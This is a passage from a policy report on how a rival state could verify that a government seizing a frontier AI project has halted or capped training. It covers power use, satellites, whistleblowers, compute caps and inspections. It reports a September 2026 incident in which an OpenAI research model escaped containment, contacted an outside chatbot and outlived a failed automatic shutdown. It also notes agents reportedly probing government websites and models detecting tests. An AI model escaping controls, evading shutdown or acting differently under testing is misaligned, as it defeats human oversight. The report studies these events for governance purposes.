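President Trump gave them no reason to reconsider. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quoted him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and saying he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted to were trying to stop American progress. Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're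 leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). If the same administration seized a project a month later and said it was for safety, a Chinese analyst would remember these remarks when judging that claim.

### Whether the export controls caused the hostile reading

Amodei published the call and the export controls together, so nobody knows how China would have answered the call alone. Much of the criticism was about the controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that when America wants help with safety but restricts China's compute, the obvious question for Beijing is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Xiang's complaint about a contradiction would also have been much weaker if Amodei hadn't brought up China's chips.

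Other objections would have remained. Ma's argument applies to any leader who would like to stay ahead, with or without export controls. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which reported the comment, added that some analysts already see the chip controls as a slowdown that America has forced on China alone.

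An earlier Chinese article, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), allows a partial comparison. It appeared in July on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, and discussed the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, along with warnings from Elon Musk, and concluded that more and more people consider the risk real. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for the accident, but did not suggest that the warnings were a trick to hold China back. Two months later Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, and the Global Times presented the whole campaign as protectionism. By then the warning came with both a call to slow down and export controls, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the controls. Zhong had also ruled out refusing to develop AI.

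The most likely explanation is that Beijing would have declined the call anyway, and that the export controls and the sentence about America's lead made the call look hostile. It was fair to read the text that way, since Amodei openly wanted both more safety and a bigger lead. The Chinese experts' main mistake was treating the concern for safety as a pretence.

It was also unclear how much the United States would give up under the proposal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in AI compute at nine to one and argues that pacing might slow it little or not at all overall. This is a good argument for pacing in Washington, but Beijing would conclude from it that the United States was giving up little, which would make the proposal a weaker signal. Some Westerners thought the United States would give up a lot, as the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s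 AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, shows.

A takeover would differ from this episode. Amodei runs a company that has Chinese competitors and is preparing a stock market listing, and he could not order anyone else to slow down. The president, who could have given such an order, dismissed the idea. A government that had actually stopped its leading project would be harder to dismiss.

China's public statements may not match what its officials think, either. The officials had a summit to prepare for, and a Global Times editorial is written partly for readers at home. In the week after the essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia University researcher quoted by The News International, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. On 26 September, the day Trump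 spoke against cooperating, the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### The warning in Qiushi

In November the Party's theory journal printed a warning much like Amodei's. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautioned that some readers may take the essay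 as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The essay makes it harder for a Chinese analyst to dismiss a safety-motivated takeover as implausible. Someone who thinks AI could threaten human survival should accept that a foreign government might fear the same thing and act on it. That is a reason to start with a higher probability of a safety motive, perhaps 25% or 30% instead of 20%.

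But Qing did not call for a slowdown. In the essay, Qing asks governments to leave industry room to experiment, set firm safety limits and begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Qing also says that repeated unilateral export controls by "individual countries" have reduced trust between the great powers and held up joint work on military AI and risk assessment. China wants the chips, so it would have reason to make this complaint whether or not it was true. Still, Chinese critics made the same complaint in September, and a government planning a halt should expect to hear it again.

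Such a government can't simply drop its export controls, since a rival with plenty of chips might reach the dangerous models first. But it can avoid adding new ones in the week of the halt and promise in the order to relax the existing ones if the rival accepts limits that both sides can check. The terms would have to leave the rival some way to catch up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A government trying to win the race would hesitate to make that offer, because it would have to relax its controls if the rival accepted.

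## Checking from outside whether training has stopped

A takeover order may ban large training runs, but the rival must still find out whether they have stopped. It will probably have no inspectors on site in the first weeks, so it must rely on remote observation, meaning what it can learn from satellites, markets, networks and spies without the other side's consent. These sources can show fairly well that a large data centre has gone idle, but they are much worse at showing what a busy one is doing and would rarely detect research on a handful of chips.

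### Buildings, heat and deliveries

Satellite photographs show buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think they are useful for spotting data centres and chip factories under construction, but unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. This limitation matters less after a takeover, because the analyst already knows where the company's main sites are. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite images to check what governments have told it, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

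Infrared images also show heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to release outdoors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and the cooling never stop. But a satellite sees a site only when it passes over, and clouds can block its view. An analyst could probably tell a full data centre from a nearly idle one this way, but would struggle to detect a drop of 20%.

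Electricity records would be more precise. Wasil and colleagues propose monitoring energy because a data centre's consumption is directly related to the number of floating-point operations it performs. A foreign analyst might get figures from a utility's accounts, grid data, or an agent with a sensor near the power line. A site powered by its own gas turbines would not appear in the grid data, but the turbines' exhaust would be visible in infrared.

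Deliveries and construction are mostly evidence about future capacity. Wasil and colleagues say customs data can reveal where important components are going. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) add suppliers' public statements and private documents as sources, since a data centre needs many specialized parts besides chips. Continued deliveries are only weak evidence of a race, because chips ordered before a genuine halt might keep arriving for months. Chips that leave the factory and never reach a known site are more worrying, because they may be going to a secret one.

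### The power use of 100,000 chips

Suppose the seized project has a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing clusters. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. It rates an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, which is higher because the server's processors, memory and fans also use power. The table's figures for each kind of work are illustrative assumptions within those ratings, and include an assumed 20% extra for cooling and power conversion.

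| What the cluster is doing | Chip (watts) | Share of other equipment (watts) | Total with 20% overhead (watts) | Whole cluster (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 650 | 450 | 1,320 | 132 |
| Inference for many customers | 500 | 400 | 1,080 | 108 |
| Idle but switched on | 100 | 250 | 420 | 42 |

If the cluster's power falls from 132 megawatts to 42, the analyst has solid evidence that training has at least slowed, because chips can't train without electricity. The government might have switched off most of the chips and kept the rest training, but 42 megawatts would run only about 32,000 chips at full load. A training run that needed the whole cluster for a month would then take more than three months.

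A rival state can learn very little from steady power use about whether training has stopped. A cluster that has switched from training to inference uses only 18% less power, which is within the error of a rough estimate from abroad. The government might have stopped training and switched every chip to serving customers, or it might have changed nothing.

A large fall in a cluster's power use can be stronger evidence that training has stopped than steady use is that it continues. Suppose that 30% of governments that stop training leave the cluster idle, while the rest find other work for it. Suppose also that power falls as far in only 3% of cases where training continues, for example because of a long repair. An analyst who starts with a 50% probability that training has stopped should raise it to 91% after seeing the fall, but lower it only to 42% if power stays steady.

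These probabilities cover only whether training has stopped at one site, not why it stopped. A racing project's cluster can also stop training between runs, or while engineers replace equipment or investigate an accident. The longer the pause lasts, the less plausible those explanations become.

An analyst with second-by-second readings of a cluster's power use could learn more than one with a daily average. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so power use rises and falls sharply. Power use for inference tends to follow customers' daily activity. But a large reinforcement learning run could look from outside like a busy chatbot, because much of its computing is inference. The model produces attempts at tasks, and a program rewards the successful ones.

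### Traffic, staff and spies

A quiet network connection doesn't prove that training has stopped either, because training can use enormous amounts of compute while sending little data outside the building. Encryption hides the content of most of the data that does leave, though an intelligence agency might notice heavy, regular traffic between two data centres training one model together.

Job moves are better evidence when many people make them. If most of the engineers who run large training jobs leave for other industries, the project will be hard to restart. New job advertisements can show that a project is growing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals.

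Publications and model releases arrive too late to help much in the first weeks. A paper may describe work from the previous year, and a company can release a model months after it finished training. An impressive release just after a halt could therefore still follow an honest halt. A series of improving models a year later would be harder to explain. Scher proposes testing models for unexplained gains in ability, but warns that researchers can't predict well how much a given amount of compute or data should improve a model. Recent models can also often detect tests. The method fails completely if the government keeps its new models secret.

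A person inside the project could reveal whether training had stopped. Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find a secret project. States could offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for themselves and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

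A spy's report still needs confirmation, because the seizing government may have planted it or the spy may know about only one building. Hacking the project's computers could produce training logs, which are much better evidence than heat or electricity use, but the access needed to read the logs may also be enough to steal the weights. A government that discovered the intrusion would reasonably treat it as attempted theft, and officials there who wanted to slow down would find it harder to defend the halt.

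### Research that can continue during a halt

AI could continue to improve even if every large cluster shut down. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an investigation by Peter Barnett, who estimated that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to invent about half of the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the example cluster, eight chips in training would use about 11 of the 132,000 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

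However, developers report that many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and some of the most important innovations help only at scale. Researchers without a big cluster could collect promising ideas during a halt, but would have to test many of them after it ended. A rival should therefore expect a project that resumes after a year to make some quick gains, even if the halt was genuine.

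AI agents make checking from outside harder. If people do most of the research, a rival can watch them, and Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands who matter. Agents can propose ideas and write the code for experiments without anyone hiring or moving a scientist. They need only inference, which a halt in training doesn't stop. A government could truthfully announce that it had stopped all training while thousands of agents designed the next training run.

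Training could also move to undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller clusters, which makes searching for a few huge buildings less effective. Whistleblowers would still help detect this, as would records that track each chip from the factory to its owner.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research, in four groups:

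- Eight deal with covert projects, and include interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve are mainly for organizations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and AI systems that review the organization's code for forbidden research.
- Five check what declared chips are doing, for example by reviewing training runs for new methods.
- Three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

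Reviewing training runs for new methods is the cleverest of these ideas. A secret laboratory might invent a method on a few hundred hidden chips, but it would want a big cluster to make full use of the method. If inspectors watch all the big clusters and know which methods were in use before the halt, an unfamiliar method would expose the laboratory. This doesn't work if the laboratory has enough hidden chips to train the final model too.

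Scher's paper assumes an international agreement, so a rival couldn't use most of the listed methods in the first weeks after a takeover. Acting alone, it could recruit whistleblowers, gather intelligence, perhaps run a sting, and test whatever models the other side released. It couldn't audit the company or read its code. Scher also guesses, informally, that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. That may be reasonable for a government that enforces its ban, but it wouldn't reassure a rival if the government itself were running the secret project.

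Even with an agreement, Scher finds verification weakest against secret data centres, which could run both small experiments and AI systems that do research. The paper leaves open how easy verification would be. Scher's doubts are more persuasive because Scher favours halting the development of superintelligence and so has some reason to want verification to look feasible.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

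OpenAI's pause from 25 September to 1 October 2026 gives a rough test of these methods, although the company imposed it itself and no government had taken over. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI also said it would start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

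A Beijing business newspaper reported that the pause affected only internal development, and that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers were working normally (北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026)). An earlier pause was also limited. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week stop in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that, but the company continued smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

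An analyst in Beijing could have checked the claim about ChatGPT by finding someone with an account, and could also have seen that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not come out. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 28 September that it was delaying the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The delay is consistent with the company being cautious, but it is weak evidence that training had stopped, since a company can withhold one model while training the next.

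The halt in training was much harder to confirm. Power use might not have fallen, because OpenAI was short of chips for its customers and could have used any suitable chips freed by the pause to serve them. Earlier that month, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to preserve capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A six-day pause is also too short to affect construction or hiring.

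The dates were no easier to check. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt to the same day, five days after the escape. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company's blog post about it came on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. KSL also dates the escape to 2 September, while TechSpot and the Beijing newspaper give 20 September. A foreign analyst who relied on the company's announcements could have believed the halt was still in place for three weeks after it ended.

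Outsiders did find some evidence without OpenAI's help. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Agents that access the internet can reveal that a project is active, and sometimes what it is working on. When OpenAI resumed training, it barred internet access for its frontier training runs, which was sensible for safety but will leave outsiders with fewer such traces.

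The incident also shows that an order to stop may not take effect right away. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A government that had just seized an unfamiliar project might need days to find and stop every job, so the rival shouldn't treat activity in the first few days as proof of bad faith.

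Even an observer who knew everything about the pause would have learned little about whether OpenAI meant to slow down for long. The company said that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. A developer trying to win a race might also pause this way, because losing control of its models could set it back by more time than hurrying would save.

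### How a government could make a halt visible

A government that wants its rival to see a halt should switch the training clusters off, instead of leaving them idle or giving the chips to customers. In the example, power would fall from 132 megawatts to almost nothing. A racing government that did the same would need another 100,000 chips elsewhere to keep its pace. It might easily hide a few thousand chips, but a second cluster of that size would need another 132 megawatts and a lot of cooling, which the rival could look for by satellite.

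Customers would object to losing service, so the government could move them to other data centres and shut down the ones the project used for training. If it instead leased the training chips to hospitals and banks, the chips' power use would stay high, but the tenants could confirm that they had them. Tenants from neutral countries would be the most convincing.

The government should also make the sites easy to watch. It could publish detailed meter readings for each data centre, preferably through a utility that it doesn't control, and leave the cooling equipment uncovered. The SALT I agreements of 1972 similarly barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification. A government can make the same promise about its data centres without waiting for a treaty.

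The government should announce when the halt begins and promise several weeks' notice before any training resumes. That promise is useful only if the rival has a chance of catching the government breaking it, which is another reason to leave the chips without power. To resume training, someone would have to turn them back on, and they would give off heat that the rival might detect before a large run could finish.

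Staff can provide evidence that satellites can't. The government could protect anyone who reports forbidden training and let engineers leave the project, with limits on the technical secrets they may reveal. The project's leader could publicly order employees to report secret work, as CIA director James Schlesinger did in 1973 when he told staff to report activities outside the agency's charter. A racing government would take a serious risk by copying these measures, because one engineer could expose it. Outside evaluators would also help if the government let them publish what they found. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including Transluce, would assess its safeguards from inside the company. A rival would want some say in choosing the evaluators, and would want them to have more access than a company gives assessors it has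 picked itself.

The government should publish a list of the AI work that will continue, including safety research and any use of AI agents, and say how many chips each activity may use. If it claimed instead that all AI research had stopped, its rival couldn't verify that, and news of one small experiment would discredit the rest of the halt.

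## Judging a published compute cap

A government that wants to slow AI without stopping all training may publish a compute cap, which limits the FLOP used to train any one model. A rival can learn little about the government's motive from the number alone, because a cap of 10^25 FLOP could severely restrict the seized project or have no effect on it, depending on the cap's definitions and exceptions.

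Developers may cross the compute thresholds now in law if they accept extra duties, so these thresholds are not caps. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the main ones. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report incidents.

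The most detailed model for an actual ban is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with approval and monitoring, and allow smaller runs without permission.

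### The terms of a cap

The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is severe. Rahman gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Three of the four proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) are looser, with one ban at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The fourth is also at 10^24.

A compute cap needs a rule for counting operations. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a government that counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation could allow runs twice as large under the same cap. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

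The cap must also define a training run. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, is only the first stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material and use reinforcement learning to improve it through practice. The draft counts all these stages as training. A cap on pretraining alone would leave a racing government free to use its chips for reinforcement learning. The text should also specify whether compute is added up across successive runs on one model, and whether the compute used to generate practice attempts counts toward the cap.

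Whom a cap binds matters especially after a takeover, because a limit on "companies" might not apply to a project the government runs. Under the draft, each state promises to obey the limits and to enforce them on everyone in its territory. A technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but the United States or China could veto the exception. A government that caps only itself would grant its own exceptions, so it should at least promise to publish each one.

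The cap also needs a stated duration, because a racing government can easily accept a cap that ends before its next large training run. The draft treaty has no end date. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

Finally, the cap needs a rule for models that already exceed it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Their draft lets people keep using these models, but treats any further training as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP.

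### How many chips a violation would need

Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated 16-bit speed of an H100. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

10^24 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so 1,000 chips would reach the draft's ban threshold in about 29 days. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach it in seven hours.

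| Size of run (FLOP) | Limit at this size | Chip-days | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts in the draft treaty | 290 | 7 hours | 3 |
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty | 29,000 | 29 days | 320 |
| 10^25 | EU testing threshold | 290,000 | 290 days | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | California threshold | 2.9 million | 8 years | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | Ban in two other proposals | 29 million | 79 years | 320,000 |

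A government could therefore break a 10^24 cap in three months with 320 chips, which would use less than half a megawatt. To make this harder, the draft requires every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24, assuming fast 8-bit arithmetic, but they would need about five years at the slower speed used here.

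That rule works only if someone can find the undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They then ask when each task becomes impossible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Inspectors can still switch off the chips they know about, and only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, but a small data centre looks like many other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with about 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or a supermarket's.

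Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hides it, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more work. About a thousand of those chips could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a month.

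The estimate of 10,000 chips comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But developers may be able to split a run among many small sites, as Rahman warns.

A rival can't check a strict cap from outside, and a cap loose enough to check may not slow the seized project. The rival should therefore concentrate on finding runs big enough to threaten it, which may be much larger than the smallest run the cap forbids. A secret run just above 10^24 would probably do little for a government that already has a frontier model. A run of 10^26 might matter a great deal, and finishing it in 90 days would take 32,000 chips and about 42 megawatts. The rival would have a fair chance of noticing an operation that size, unless the government hid it well.

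Small violations are also hard to prove. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but seismologists disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from its tremors. Estimates of a training run's compute from its electricity use would be rough too. A government that wants to avoid such disputes should keep its runs well below its own cap.

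### Why a fixed cap loosens

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Chips could spread too widely to track, and better methods could let developers train dangerous models below any practical compute threshold. Someone could build a dangerous model before limits take effect. Restraint could also become politically impossible, for example because the economy depends on AI or states refuse inspections.

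Better methods are the most direct threat to a cap. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take 3 × 10^24 FLOP today at the slowest rate, or 6 × 10^25 at the fastest, which is close to the estimate for GPT-5.

This progress also makes violations easier to hide. Suppose the rival fears a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, which requires 32,000 chips running for 90 days. The number of chips needed would fall below 10,000 after about 13 months at the slowest rate of progress, or three and a half months at the fastest. A rival that can detect dangerous runs from outside when the cap begins may therefore be unable to do so a year later.

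Recent evidence suggests that better methods matter a lot. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research.

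A government that means to slow AI should lower its cap over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the cap must fall at the same rate to keep that ability out of reach. A racing government would prefer to leave the cap unchanged, which would permit more capable AI each year. The draft treaty lets the technical body's director change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

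Even a falling cap on training would not cover what a government can do with a model afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Yet a model can often do better with more inference, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. In the paper's example, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference.

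The worst gap in a cap on training compute is that it can't contain models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that developers make many copies of the weights during ordinary training. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. If the seized project has already finished a dangerous model, the government would have to control inference as well as training.

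### Limits on something other than FLOP

Because of these weaknesses, researchers have proposed other limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, along with other measurements. A company would pass each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would tighten automatically as methods improved, since a more efficient run would reach it sooner. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss would not capture any gains from reinforcement learning.

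A government could also limit the share of a project's chips used for research to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which this research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. A limit on the share covers the many small experiments that a limit on single runs ignores. But a project that acquired 3.3 times as many chips could do as much research with 20% of them as it once did with 66%, so a rival should also ask for a limit on the total number of chips.

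*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests another rule, under which companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training finished. This would directly slow the use of AI to build better AI. A foreign analyst would find it very hard to check without access to the project's records, whereas a large training run at least needs many chips.

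### Caps that would suit a racing government

The easiest cap for a racing government to accept is one above anything it plans to train, and an outsider may not recognise such a cap. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November that a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. According to McCandlish, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without exceeding a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but an analyst who relied on Sacks's figure for leading models would think that this cap cut the largest runs by nine-tenths.

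According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether the largest Claude models used more compute. Companies usually keep such numbers secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside. A government that controls the project can publish the cap together with the sizes of its last few runs and of the next one it had planned. Without those figures, a rival can't tell how much the government is giving up.

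A government can also design a cap that mainly restricts others. It might exempt its own military laboratories, or enforce the limit on foreign companies by denying them chips. As with a complete halt, a cap is better evidence of a safety motive if it covers every domestic developer, but even then it can favour some of them. Sacks warned that the costs of a 10^25 threshold would fall on smaller developers and might help their better-funded competitors. McCandlish thought the 10^25 threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient training methods had kept many Claude models below the existing one.

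A uniform limit may also preserve a lead. If the seized project already has a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, and the government proposes that nobody train above 10^24 again, its rival would have to stay below a thousandth of that compute. But exempting the existing model is weak evidence of a race, because even a safety-motivated government couldn't prove that it had deleted the model. Such a government could ban further training of the model and tell the rival what it was still using the model for.

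The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was stricter about existing weapons. It listed by name the warships each navy would scrap, so the leading powers visibly lost ships. But it also fixed the capital-ship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers resented Japan's lower limit, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A rival could likewise believe a compute cap is sincere and still reject it.

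A cap should change the analyst's mind much more if someone can check compliance. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the analyst starts with a 20% probability of a safety motive. If 80% of safety-motivated governments and 60% of racing ones would announce a loose cap, the likelihood ratio is 1.3, and the announcement raises that probability only to 25%. Perhaps 40% of safety-motivated governments would announce a strict cap that covers their own laboratories. If the rival could catch violations, perhaps only 4% of racing governments would announce it, and the probability would rise from 20% to 71%. If racing governments could cheat without being caught, perhaps 20% of them would announce it, and the probability would rise only to 33%.

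### Law, decree or reciprocity

A decree is the fastest way to impose a cap, since the government can include it in the takeover order, but the government can cancel the cap just as quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rival should treat a cap set by decree as current policy that could change within a day.

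A law usually takes longer to pass and repeal than a decree. The rival can also learn from the debate who supports the cap and who might try to remove it. But a law provides little protection if the legislature always follows the leadership, and it is hardly better than a decree if the president can secretly waive the limit for national security. Ordinary penalties also won't restrain a state that runs the project itself. Violations of California's law carry penalties of up to $1 million, which a government could ignore or pay to itself.

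A reciprocal cap applies only if the rival accepts a similar one. An honest government has good reason to want this condition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Lifland and colleagues think that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If they are right, a one-sided cap gives up less of the American lead, so it is weaker evidence that Washington means to slow AI.

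A racing government can offer a reciprocal cap without giving up anything. It can set conditions that it expects the rival to reject, then blame the rival and continue training. Requiring verification first could have the same effect, because the cap might never begin. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

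A government that wants its rival to trust its compute cap should start the cap before the rival agrees to anything. It could impose the cap by decree for a year, apply it to its own laboratories, and ask the legislature to make it law within that year. It could promise to extend the cap if the rival adopted the same one, and to give several months' notice before ending it if the rival refused. The first year has to include the date of the project's next large training run.

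## Judging an offer of inspections

A rival can catch small violations of a compute cap only with people or instruments inside the data centres. A government that has seized a project could admit inspectors quickly, because it controls the guards, the staff and the machines. It could also make an offer that sounds generous but gives the rival nothing useful. To judge an offer, an analyst has to know what inspectors could learn with the tools available at the time, and what an honest government would risk by admitting them.

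### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would start by counting the chips. They could compare serial numbers with the chipmaker's delivery records, put tamper-evident seals on racks that are meant to stay off, and watch the gates for chips coming or going. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of the gates as feasible in under two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras and the START nuclear treaty provides a model. The easiest part of a halt to verify is that sealed racks stay without power, because inspectors don't need to know anything about the software.

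For chips that stay on, inspectors could read the logs of which jobs ran where and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation:

FLOP used = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second ran for 30 days. They would have done about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, but only about 10^24 at 4%. An operator could therefore hide most of a training run by understating utilization. A low figure would look plausible for chips that serve customers, because those chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A government could also rewrite the project's logs, so inspectors would want copies from outside suppliers.

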